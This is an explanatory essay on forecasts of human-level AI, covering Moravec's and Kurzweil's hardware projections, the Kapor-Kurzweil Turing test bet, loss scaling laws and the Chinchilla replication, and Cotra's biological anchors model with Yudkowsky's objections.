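Whether the hardware forecast came true depends on which operations one counts. The table uses graphics cards because they are the cheapest widely available source of arithmetic. It compares Nvidia's RTX 3080, released in 2020 for $699, with the RTX 5080, released in January 2025 for $999, scaling their peak speeds to $1,000 at list price. The last column projects the 2025 figures forward at Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year, which is probably generous, because the RTX 5080 offers only about a third more performance per dollar than the RTX 3080.

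| Operations per second for $1,000 | 2020 | Early 2025 | Late 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | 4 × 10¹³ | 6 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 16-bit matrix arithmetic | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 4-bit matrix arithmetic | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ |

The lower rows count the multiplications and additions that make up most of a neural network's computation, done with less precise numbers. Neither card is a complete computer, and real programs run well below peak speed.

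Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ holds up well. He counted ordinary computer instructions, so the first row is the closest match, and by that measure $1,000 now buys about enough computing to reach his threshold. For matrix arithmetic, $1,000 already bought enough in 2020.

$1,000 still does not buy Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2020 it bought between a two-hundredth and a fifteenth of that, and even the most favorable figure for late 2026 is about a fifth. The bottom rows are the fair comparison because his projections from 2000 onward count neural-network connection calculations, which he assumed were at least a hundred times cheaper than conventional ones. Strictly, each connection calculation is a multiplication plus an addition, which chipmakers count as two operations, so his shortfall is about twice as large.

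Kurzweil's fitted curve gives 1.1 × 10¹⁵ for 2020, less than twice the 4-bit figure, and 1.1 × 10¹⁷ for 2026, nearly 60 times the projected figure. He was roughly right about the level in 2020 if one counts 4-bit operations, but the acceleration he expected afterward did not happen.

He did better on supercomputers. The book has them reaching 10¹⁶ early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011.

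### The bet on a Turing test

In 2002 Kurzweil publicly bet on his forecast date against Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Kapor predicts that no computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029. The stake is $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if he loses.

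The test they agreed on in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) is demanding. Three judges interview the computer and three people by text, for two hours each. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges have to rank it at least as human as two of the three people.

Kurzweil has not tried to win the bet on easier terms. When the organizers of a 2014 contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, he rejected the claim. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he said he expected a long period of dubious claims. The bet is still open, and in September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the bet's version of the test in time.

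The best experiment so far used a much shorter test. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each round, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system side by side for five minutes, then chose which one was human. Some models received instructions to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Over 1,023 games, interrogators chose the AI system this often:

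| System | Undergraduates | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

A perfect imitation would score about 50%. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with its persona over the real human 73% of the time overall. ELIZA's low scores show that the interrogators were not just guessing.

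This is strong evidence that a model can pass for a person in a short chat. But among undergraduates, the same model's score fell from 69% to 28% without its persona, so the result depends heavily on the persona. Most interrogators made small talk. The few who said something bizarre or told the system to ignore its instructions were the most accurate, and a judge with two hours would have time to try both.

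Even if Kurzweil won, that would not confirm his full forecast. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly said that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". A two-hour text conversation can't test whether an AI could run a warehouse or finish a month-long project.

### Quiggin's objection

Quiggin took the hardware trend seriously but doubted that cheap computing would necessarily transform the economy. If computing becomes a thousand times cheaper over twenty years, people might do mostly the same things with it at almost no cost, and computing's contribution to growth would shrink toward zero. Or digital methods might take over one industry after another, and the whole economy might grow at roughly the pace of Moore's law.

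Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, meaning the percentage by which its use rises when its price falls by 1%. As computing gets cheaper, total spending on it rises if the elasticity is above one and falls if it is below one. Only a value very close to one gives the steady growth of recent decades, so Quiggin called this a knife-edge. He suggested that problems like weather forecasting might keep the elasticity near one, because each equal improvement in the forecast takes a multiple of the previous computing power. In 2005 he guessed that it was a bit above one.

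Quiggin (2026) reissued the review in *The Singularity has been postponed* on October 19, 2026, with a subtitle that puts superhuman AI 20 years away, "like fusion power". In November, he applied the argument to the AI boom in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026). He thinks it slightly more plausible that AI will transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave many others largely unaffected, and that investors will lose most of the money they have put into data centers.

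One of his readers pointed out to him in 2005 that computing had spread fast, from a couple of government machines in the 1940s to cars and phones. That looks like an elasticity well above one. A better reply is that the elasticity may change.

A company has limited use for a faster spreadsheet, but if software could do an employee's job, the company could spend its payroll on computing. Demand for today's systems is a poor guide to demand for systems that could replace employees. Quiggin grants much of this when he writes that AI would take over the economy if super-intelligent agents became a reality.

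His argument therefore concerns the consequences of cheap computing and is little help in predicting when machines will match people. The 20 years in his subtitle do not follow from it either. The argument does matter for forecasts that assume training budgets will keep growing, because disappointing revenue could stop that growth.

### If 2029 turns out to be right

Even if human-level AI arrives by 2029, Kurzweil's explanation would still be wrong on two points. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second in about 2020, but at the measured price trend of 49% a year, it will do so in about 2031 on 4-bit arithmetic and 2034 on 16-bit. He also expected the software to come mainly from studying the brain. With the measured price trend and his own ten-year allowance for software, his method would now give a date in the 2040s.

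Kurzweil's schedule roughly holds if the brain estimate is Moravec's 10¹⁴, the bottom of Kurzweil's own range. On 16-bit arithmetic, hardware then reached parity by 2020, and adding ten years gives about 2030. But this agreement is very weak evidence for the forecast, because it depends on choosing the brain estimate after seeing the hardware figures.

Like Moravec, Kurzweil tied his date to a $1,000 machine. But many users can share the hardware in a data center, so a capable system can exist long before an individual can afford the hardware to run it.

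Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, drew a different argument from Kurzweil's work. On his blog, he gave a probability distribution for when human-level AI would arrive, with a mean of 2028. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he still gave a 50% chance that it would arrive by that year. He said he had formed this view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The agreement between his date and Kurzweil's is therefore not independent support for either.

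Legg concluded from the book that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. Methods that could use them would become more valuable, so researchers would have a strong incentive to find some. This argument fits the history of language models much better than brain scanning does, and it gives a reason to expect better software to follow better hardware. But it doesn't specify how much computing power and data human-level AI would take, so the date could be off by decades even if the argument is right.

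## What the loss scaling laws measure and how well they predict

Scaling laws put numbers on part of what Legg's argument left open, with a language model's loss as the measure of progress.

### The first fits

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary, and the training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The researchers then measured the models' loss on text they had held back from training.

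The loss followed a power law, so multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplied the loss by a fixed factor. When compute was used as efficiently as possible, the loss was proportional to C^−0.050, where C is training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%. This held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and a logarithmic curve fitted clearly worse. The network's proportions had little effect on the loss, which changed by only a few percent when the ratio of width to depth changed by a factor of 40.

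These formulas had no minimum loss, so they implied that a model at large enough scale would predict every token perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to level off somewhere beyond their data, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.

### The Chinchilla formula

Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reported on more than 400 models that the team had trained at DeepMind to learn how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more text. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The earlier fit implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team found that both should grow by about the same factor, roughly 3.2.

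The disagreement came partly from the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Training works best when this rate declines over the planned length of the run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all their models, which distorted the losses of shorter runs. Many of their models were also very small. Their curve was smooth over many orders of magnitude, but it described the results of a training method that could be improved.

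Hoffmann's team fitted this formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on limited text. The second and third terms together are the excess loss, the part that scale can remove.

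The formula covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not later reinforcement learning or the computation the model uses while answering.

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. To test their advice, Hoffmann's team used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Putting each model's parameter and token counts into the formula gives the following:

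| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Model-size term | Data term | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Gopher was already so large that more parameters would have barely reduced its loss, but it was trained on too little text. By the same formula, a model that divided compute optimally between parameters and training text could have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of the compute.

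Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in all 19 categories of a standard collection, from computer code to patents. Its training used nearly 200 times as much compute as the largest of the team's fixed-budget experiments, so the comparison tested the team's advice outside the range of compute it was based on. But this was only one comparison, and Chinchilla also benefited from a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters.

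An excess loss of 0.25 nats is small in one sense. On a geometric average, Chinchilla gives the actual next token about 78% of the probability that an ideal predictor would. Chinchilla's total predicted loss of 1.94 nats is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely tokens, compared with between five and six for the ideal predictor.

### What more compute buys

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with a given compute budget can choose the N and D that minimize the sum of the two shrinking terms. With that choice, the excess loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β). Using the published constants, αβ/(α + β) is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.15.

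| Training compute (FLOP) | Excess loss (nats) | Predicted loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 0.45 | 2.14 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.22 | 1.91 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.11 | 1.80 |
| 10²⁸ | 0.05 | 1.74 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the excess loss. Epoch AI reports that training compute grows fivefold per year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes just under three years.

How much halving the excess loss matters depends on which errors remain. If they mostly concern arbitrary choices of wording, there is little left to gain. If they include tokens that depend on following a long argument, the last tenth of a nat could matter more than the first whole nat. The formula averages over all tokens, so it can't distinguish these cases.

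### Forecasts of larger runs

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of this kind. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor, L(C) = aC^b + c, to the losses of smaller models trained in the same way as GPT-4. Each used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and for the loss forecast the gap was up to 10,000-fold, according to the report. The researchers made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's main training run began, without using any partial results from it. GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data, was very close to the prediction.

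This is strong evidence that a careful developer can extrapolate loss a long way. But OpenAI published the result as a chart, without stating the numerical error, and withheld the model's size and training compute, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation. Companies also have little reason to publicize failed forecasts.

The forecast for Delphi, a set of models from the open research project Marin, is easier to check because the developers registered it in advance and released the models. They fitted a scaling law to small runs that used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. According to Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of one of the models, the law predicted the final loss of a 10²³ FLOP run to within 0.2%. That run trained a model with 25 billion parameters and used about 300 times the compute of the largest of the small runs.

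The same formula works on data unrelated to language. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted it to models trained on particle-collision data with at most 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They then trained five larger models with up to 113 times as much compute. The formula's predictions were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst.

Forecast accuracy depends heavily on how one fits the curve. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several ways of predicting the loss of the seven largest Delphi runs from the small ones. The Marin team's forecast was off by 0.018 nats on average, while a plain Chinchilla formula fitted to the same small runs was off by 0.149 nats.

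### From a loss back to a compute budget

In all these tests, the researchers predicted the loss from a known amount of compute. A forecaster who wants a date for human-level AI usually has to do the reverse, choosing a loss and estimating the compute needed to reach it. This is much harder because the curve is flat. With the published Chinchilla constants, a 1% error in the loss corresponds to a 1.7-fold error in compute at 10²⁴ FLOP and about a threefold error at 10²⁶.

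In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs using the standard procedure, then searched for other constants that fitted each set at least as well. When they extended the resulting curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146.

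Some of that spread arises because the standard fitting procedure often stops before it reaches the best available fit. But a better procedure doesn't eliminate the problem. In an example with artificial data, two curves with fitting errors within 1% of the minimum still differed 75-fold.

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a 14-fold difference in compute shifts the forecast date by only about 1.6 years, and a 146-fold difference by about 3.1. If budgets stopped growing and only chip performance per dollar improved, the same differences would shift the date by roughly 7 to 13 years. These figures are for an extrapolation of only two and a half orders of magnitude, and a forecast that reaches further would have a wider spread.

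Standard error bars can be too narrow when a scaling law is extrapolated. In a simulation from *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, standard 95% intervals contained only 61% of the results at scales beyond the fitted range.

The choice of formula also affects how accurate the predictions are. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a variant in which the effects of model size and data interact. Fitted to a full grid of training runs, the two predicted the most distant held-out models about equally well. With a sparser selection of runs, the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times the variant's.

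### The failed replication

Hoffmann's team had estimated the best split between size and text in three ways, and the formula above came from the third. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce it. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 training runs from a chart in the paper, reading each loss from the color of a dot. They set aside five outliers and fitted the formula to the rest:

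L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

The original constants did not fit the recovered data. They also implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20 and the other two methods supported that ratio. The published confidence interval for the best split was so narrow that justifying it would have required about 600,000 training runs.

One cause was that the paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at typical dataset sizes. The other was that the fitting program had stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. Hoffmann's team confirmed the second mistake.

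The corrected formula still supports the practical advice, giving about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the advice holds up under changes to the original analysis.

The correction matters more for forecasting. At 10²² FLOP, close to the range of the experiments, both versions of the formula predict a loss of 2.14 nats. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the original predicts 1.80 and the corrected one 1.88. The original reaches 1.88 with less than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so their estimates of the compute needed for that loss differ by a factor of 37. Under the corrected formula, no amount of compute would reach a loss of 1.80, because the floor is 1.82.

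The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues lowers Chinchilla's estimated excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds the floor, from 0.25 nats to 0.16. Nobody has measured the floor, which is the loss the fitted curve predicts for an infinite model trained on infinite text. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of it has a standard error of 0.03. That is about half the excess loss of 0.06 that their formula predicts for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold stated as total loss is therefore more reliable than one stated as excess loss, at least near the range of the data.

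### Tokenizers and the kind of text

The constants also depend on the dataset and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If a tokenizer uses longer pieces, each piece is harder to guess, so the loss per token rises even if the model understands the text equally well. For this reason, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the scale constants in their formulas had no fundamental meaning. Hoffmann's floor of 1.69 nats is also specific to its dataset and tokenizer rather than a property of English.

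Loss varies widely between kinds of text, even when measured in bits per byte, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Chinchilla's loss was 0.34 bits per byte on computer code and 1.03 on chat logs from a software forum. A developer who put more code into the training and test data would report a lower loss without having built a better model. A forecaster who takes a threshold from one dataset and a scaling law from another would be comparing different quantities.

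The exponents seem to carry over to other datasets somewhat better. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a web collection and on code from GitHub, model size and the amount of training text still had to grow at similar rates.

### The supply of text

If model size and training text have to grow in proportion, each hundredfold increase in compute requires about ten times as much text. Hoffmann's team projected that the best use of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be to train a trillion-parameter model on 21 trillion tokens. A ten-trillion-parameter model would need 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP and 216 trillion tokens, more than 150 times what Chinchilla used. With compute growing fivefold a year, the text requirement more than doubles every year, while the supply of new human-written text grows far more slowly.

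If training text runs out at 20 trillion tokens, the formula's data term stays at 0.08 nats with the original constants, or 0.03 with the corrected ones, however large the model becomes. More compute can then reduce only the model-size term, so the reducible loss no longer halves with each hundredfold increase in compute.

Developers can train on the same text several times, and Chinchilla's own training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. But Hoffmann's team fitted their formula to runs that used less than one full pass through the data. With repeated text, a model can start to memorize its examples, and its loss on new ones then rises as the model gets bigger. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) reports this overfitting in small experiments with images of handwritten digits. The Chinchilla formula can't represent it, because the formula's size term always falls as the model grows. Text written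 by other models may also help, but the formula's constants don't measure how much.

### How far the laws extend

No accepted theory predicts where the curves stop. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws, and that this made it hard to know when to trust them. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it was still unclear five years later why cross-entropy loss falls as a power law.

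Hoffmann's team had theoretical reasons for dividing the loss into three terms, but they had to find the formula's numerical values by experiment. Results for simpler systems suggested that both exponents should be about one half, whereas the fitted values were 0.34 and 0.28. The team also saw some curvature in their data, so projections from the smallest models differed from projections from the largest.

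Kaplan's team estimated where their scaling laws would fail. Their compute law predicted that loss would fall steadily, but their data law limited how low it could go with the amount of text they recommended, which grew slowly with compute. The two curves crossed at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days (8.6 × 10²³ FLOP), give or take a factor of ten. The laws had to break down by that point, and the team conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance there.

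Chinchilla used about two thirds of that compute, and leading developers have since used far more. The contradiction came mostly from the advice to add text slowly. If text grows in step with model size, the crossing point moves much further out. The predicted limit therefore depended on a training recipe and was weak evidence about language models in general. The same could be true of the limits and gains that people predict from today's formulas. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that a change in the data or the optimization method can change the curve itself.

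Small experiments are also easy to get wrong. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that published scaling-law estimates have been hard to reproduce. It finds that the laws hold even for models with a few million parameters if researchers tune the training rigorously, but it still advises care in extrapolating them.

### Compared with the price of computing

People also fitted curves to measurements of the price of computing. Moravec's data covered 150 machines and Kurzweil's covered 49, spanning most of a century, whereas the language-model laws are a few years old. The older and newer forecasts therefore both have data and a good fit.

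Moravec's hardware curve plots calculations per second per $1,000, which describes a machine whatever software it runs. That curve would look much the same if nobody had ever worked on AI. The scaling laws instead plot loss, which measures how well a learning system performs. If transformers had stopped learning from additional compute somewhere between the small runs and GPT-4, OpenAI's forecast would have failed, but Moravec's hardware curve would still have held. His ladder of vision tasks came closer to a testable forecast, but it had five rungs and no formula whose error could be measured.

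A scaling law contains no dates, however, so a forecaster who wants one has to add a projection of training budgets, which depends on spending and on the same falling price of computing that Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated. The loss also measures only how well a model predicts text. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide qualitative changes in what models can do, and they left it to later work to test whether a lower loss improves performance on tasks people care about.

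## Cotra's model combining brain size with training laws

A scaling law doesn't specify how good a model has to be to count as human-level. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based that threshold on the brain, as Moravec and Kurzweil had done with theirs. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), the brain's processing power sets the size of a model, and a training law sets the compute needed to train it. Comparing that requirement with the compute developers can afford gives a date.

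Cotra's target is a "transformative model", a single model whose copies, run in large numbers, would count as transformative AI. She defines transformative AI as AI that would make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now.

### From the brain to a training run

Cotra's formula is:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does per subjective second, the time in which it processes as much information as a person does in one second. A language model reads three or four words in a subjective second. P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples the model needs, where K is about 1,700 and α is about 0.8. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience in each example.

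Cotra started her estimate of F from an investigation by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith. In Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith describes consulting more than 30 experts and using four estimation methods. He judged 10¹⁵ FLOP/s probably sufficient, but the inputs are very uncertain. In the figures Cotra takes from his work, the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second. That gives between 10¹³ and 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second, a 200-fold range, and the number of FLOP per signal adds further uncertainty.

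Cotra used 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and 10¹⁶ for the model, because she expected engineers' designs to be somewhat less efficient than nature's. She then assumed about 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, roughly in line with existing networks. This gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than her estimate of the number of synapses in the brain.

The formula magnifies errors in the brain estimate. If the brain does ten times as much computation, the model needs ten times as much computation per second and ten times as many parameters. Training that many parameters requires 6.3 times as many examples, so training compute rises 63-fold. The 200-fold range in synaptic signals becomes a range of about 14,000-fold in training compute. In Moravec's forecast, a tenfold error in the brain estimate changed the threshold only tenfold.

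The training law also predates Chinchilla. For 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, it gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would give about nine times as many, if one token counts as one example.

### Horizon length

Horizon length is the amount of experience a model needs before it is clear whether a small change made it better or worse. When a model predicts the next word, this is clear immediately. A model learning to run a company might have to act for months before anyone could judge the result, so each training example would include months of computation. Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

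Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from how slowly models learn. GPT-3 trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet it was much less useful than a person in almost any job. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. She thought researchers were unlikely to write such a good learning algorithm by hand, so they would have to train a model to be a good learner. Comparing how well two models learn requires letting both of them learn something, which could take a long time. Evolution selected animals for their ability to learn over generations that lasted months or years.

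But developers can shorten the horizon in several ways. A model can imitate experts, or people can reward behavior they expect to be useful later, much as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth. A model can also build long chains of reasoning from short steps. Some skills learned on short tasks carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota beat strong human players with a training horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about 20, because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

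When a task mixes short and long skills, the effective horizon depends on how much training the long ones need. In one of Cotra's simple models, the shortest skills take a fixed share of the training examples, the next-shortest take the same share of the remainder, and so on. A share of 80% gives an effective horizon of 15 minutes, and a share of 20% gives 4.4 years. Training would take about 150,000 times as much compute in the second case, and in 2020 there was little evidence for choosing between the two shares.

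### The six anchors

Cotra divided the possible horizons into three ranges and added three estimates based on other biological quantities. She gave each of these six "anchors" a weight and reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them are too low.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
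| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes per example | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-level computation, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years per example | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
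| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

For the lifetime anchor, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s over a billion seconds comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000 because models need far more experience than children do. She then cut off the low end of the range, reasoning that if 10²³ FLOP were enough, some company would already have trained such a model. The cut raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

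The evolution anchor assumes that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each with roughly the nervous system of a nematode, a tiny worm that performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP/s. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, their computation adds up to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The weights are Cotra's judgments, and she expected other people to choose different ones. For example, she doubted the genome anchor because it implied that a model that learns new video games as fast as a person could have been trained for a few million dollars, and nobody had managed to train one.

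### The medium-horizon anchor worked through to a date

The median medium horizon is 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds. Multiplying 10¹⁶ FLOP per second by 32,000 seconds and 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples gives 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra combined whole probability distributions instead of central values, and her median is lower, at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

To turn this into a date, she assumed that the most expensive training run in 2025 would cost $1 billion, at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. After that, the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, and spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. For this anchor, better methods would halve the compute required every two years, up to a thousandfold reduction. The table uses these assumptions, with gains from better methods starting in 2020 and US GDP growing 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020.

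| Year | Largest budget | FLOP per dollar | Affordable FLOP | Required FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10³³ |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10³² |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ |
| 2044 | $430 billion | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ |

On this anchor alone, a transformative model becomes affordable in about 2044. The full mixture gives a later date, because 35% of the weight is on the long-horizon anchor, the evolution anchor and "none of these". According to Epoch AI's summary, the probability is 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

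*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions about prices, spending and methods with those of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Replacing her assumptions with the superforecasters' median answers lowers the model's probability of transformative AI by 2050 from about 46% to about 20%.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that even a careful estimate of the brain's computation can't be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an imagined dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, he points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy so differently that the comparison is worthless, and he expects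 the same to be true of computation.

He argues that the arrival date depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computation a mind takes given that knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the hardware. Before deep learning, hardly anyone in AI would have thought to estimate the computation needed for a huge separate training phase, because AI programs mostly didn't have one. He expected the method that first produces human-level AI to differ just as much from the one Cotra modeled, unless it arrived very soon.

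The comparison with watts goes too far, because scaling laws relate a model's loss to compute and no similar laws hold for power consumption. But scaling laws don't show how much compute is enough for human-level AI, and Yudkowsky is right that the brain may be a poor guide to that amount.

His best argument was that Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. She assumed that the required compute halved roughly every two to three years. He said this would mean that the methods of 2006 could match any AI result of 2021 with only about 50 times the compute. He found that absurd, since in 2006 researchers could barely train networks more than a few layers deep. If the required compute had instead halved every eight months, as Ho and colleagues later estimated for language models, the factor over those 15 years would be about six million.

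Yudkowsky mostly suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to Cotra's brain size would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. No developer is known to have trained a model that large, with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. But GPT-4's loss matched OpenAI's forecast, and later models are far more capable than GPT-4. Other kinds of training produced part of that improvement, so these results don't strictly refute his guess, but they show no sign of an early plateau.

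### The replies in defense of the method

Holden Karnofsky replied that most of Yudkowsky's critique was aimed at assumptions Cotra doesn't make. She never claimed that developers would build transformative AI by training one brain-sized network. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard and still finds the method useful. Training a giant network with known methods is a brute-force approach. If it would work, the date when it becomes affordable is roughly the latest date transformative AI would arrive, because a better idea would only bring it sooner.

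In the dialogue, Yudkowsky has Open Philanthropy make much the same point and concedes that it has some merit. But he doubts that the brute-force approach would work at all. The upper limit therefore depends on the bridge assumption that a network of this size, trained on this much data, would have the necessary abilities. Cotra gave about an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor, or something requiring less compute, would work, largely because she saw no strong reason to expect failure.

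Carl Shulman, who also researches AI forecasting, defended the emphasis on hardware. He argued that forecasters should focus most on compute because it had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of AI researchers had grown by only a few. He thought evolution's example made extremely high compute requirements implausible. Spending was rising so fast that he expected developers to cross much of the remaining range of requirements within a decade or so, so he gave that decade a large share of the probability for human-level AI. Spending has since grown much as he expected.

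A comparison of chess programs from the same debate shows how hard it is to separate the contributions of hardware and software. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning far more than a thousandfold, so hardware looks more important. But if the target is 2015's level of play, software looks more important, because the old programs could hardly reach that level on any computer. The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the target, which is partly why Cotra's forecast went wrong.

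### Measured growth since 2020

In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026). By his account, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, with training compute growing 3.6-fold and better methods contributing a further factor of 3.0. Cotra was fairly close on spending and chip prices but assumed a factor of only about 1.3 for methods. That underestimate accounts for about three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

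A single rate of 3.6 simplifies her model, in which growth slows after 2025. In the medium-horizon example above, effective compute grows only about 2.6-fold a year from 2025 until the limits on spending and methods start to constrain it. The measured rate exceeds this by even more than it exceeds 3.6.

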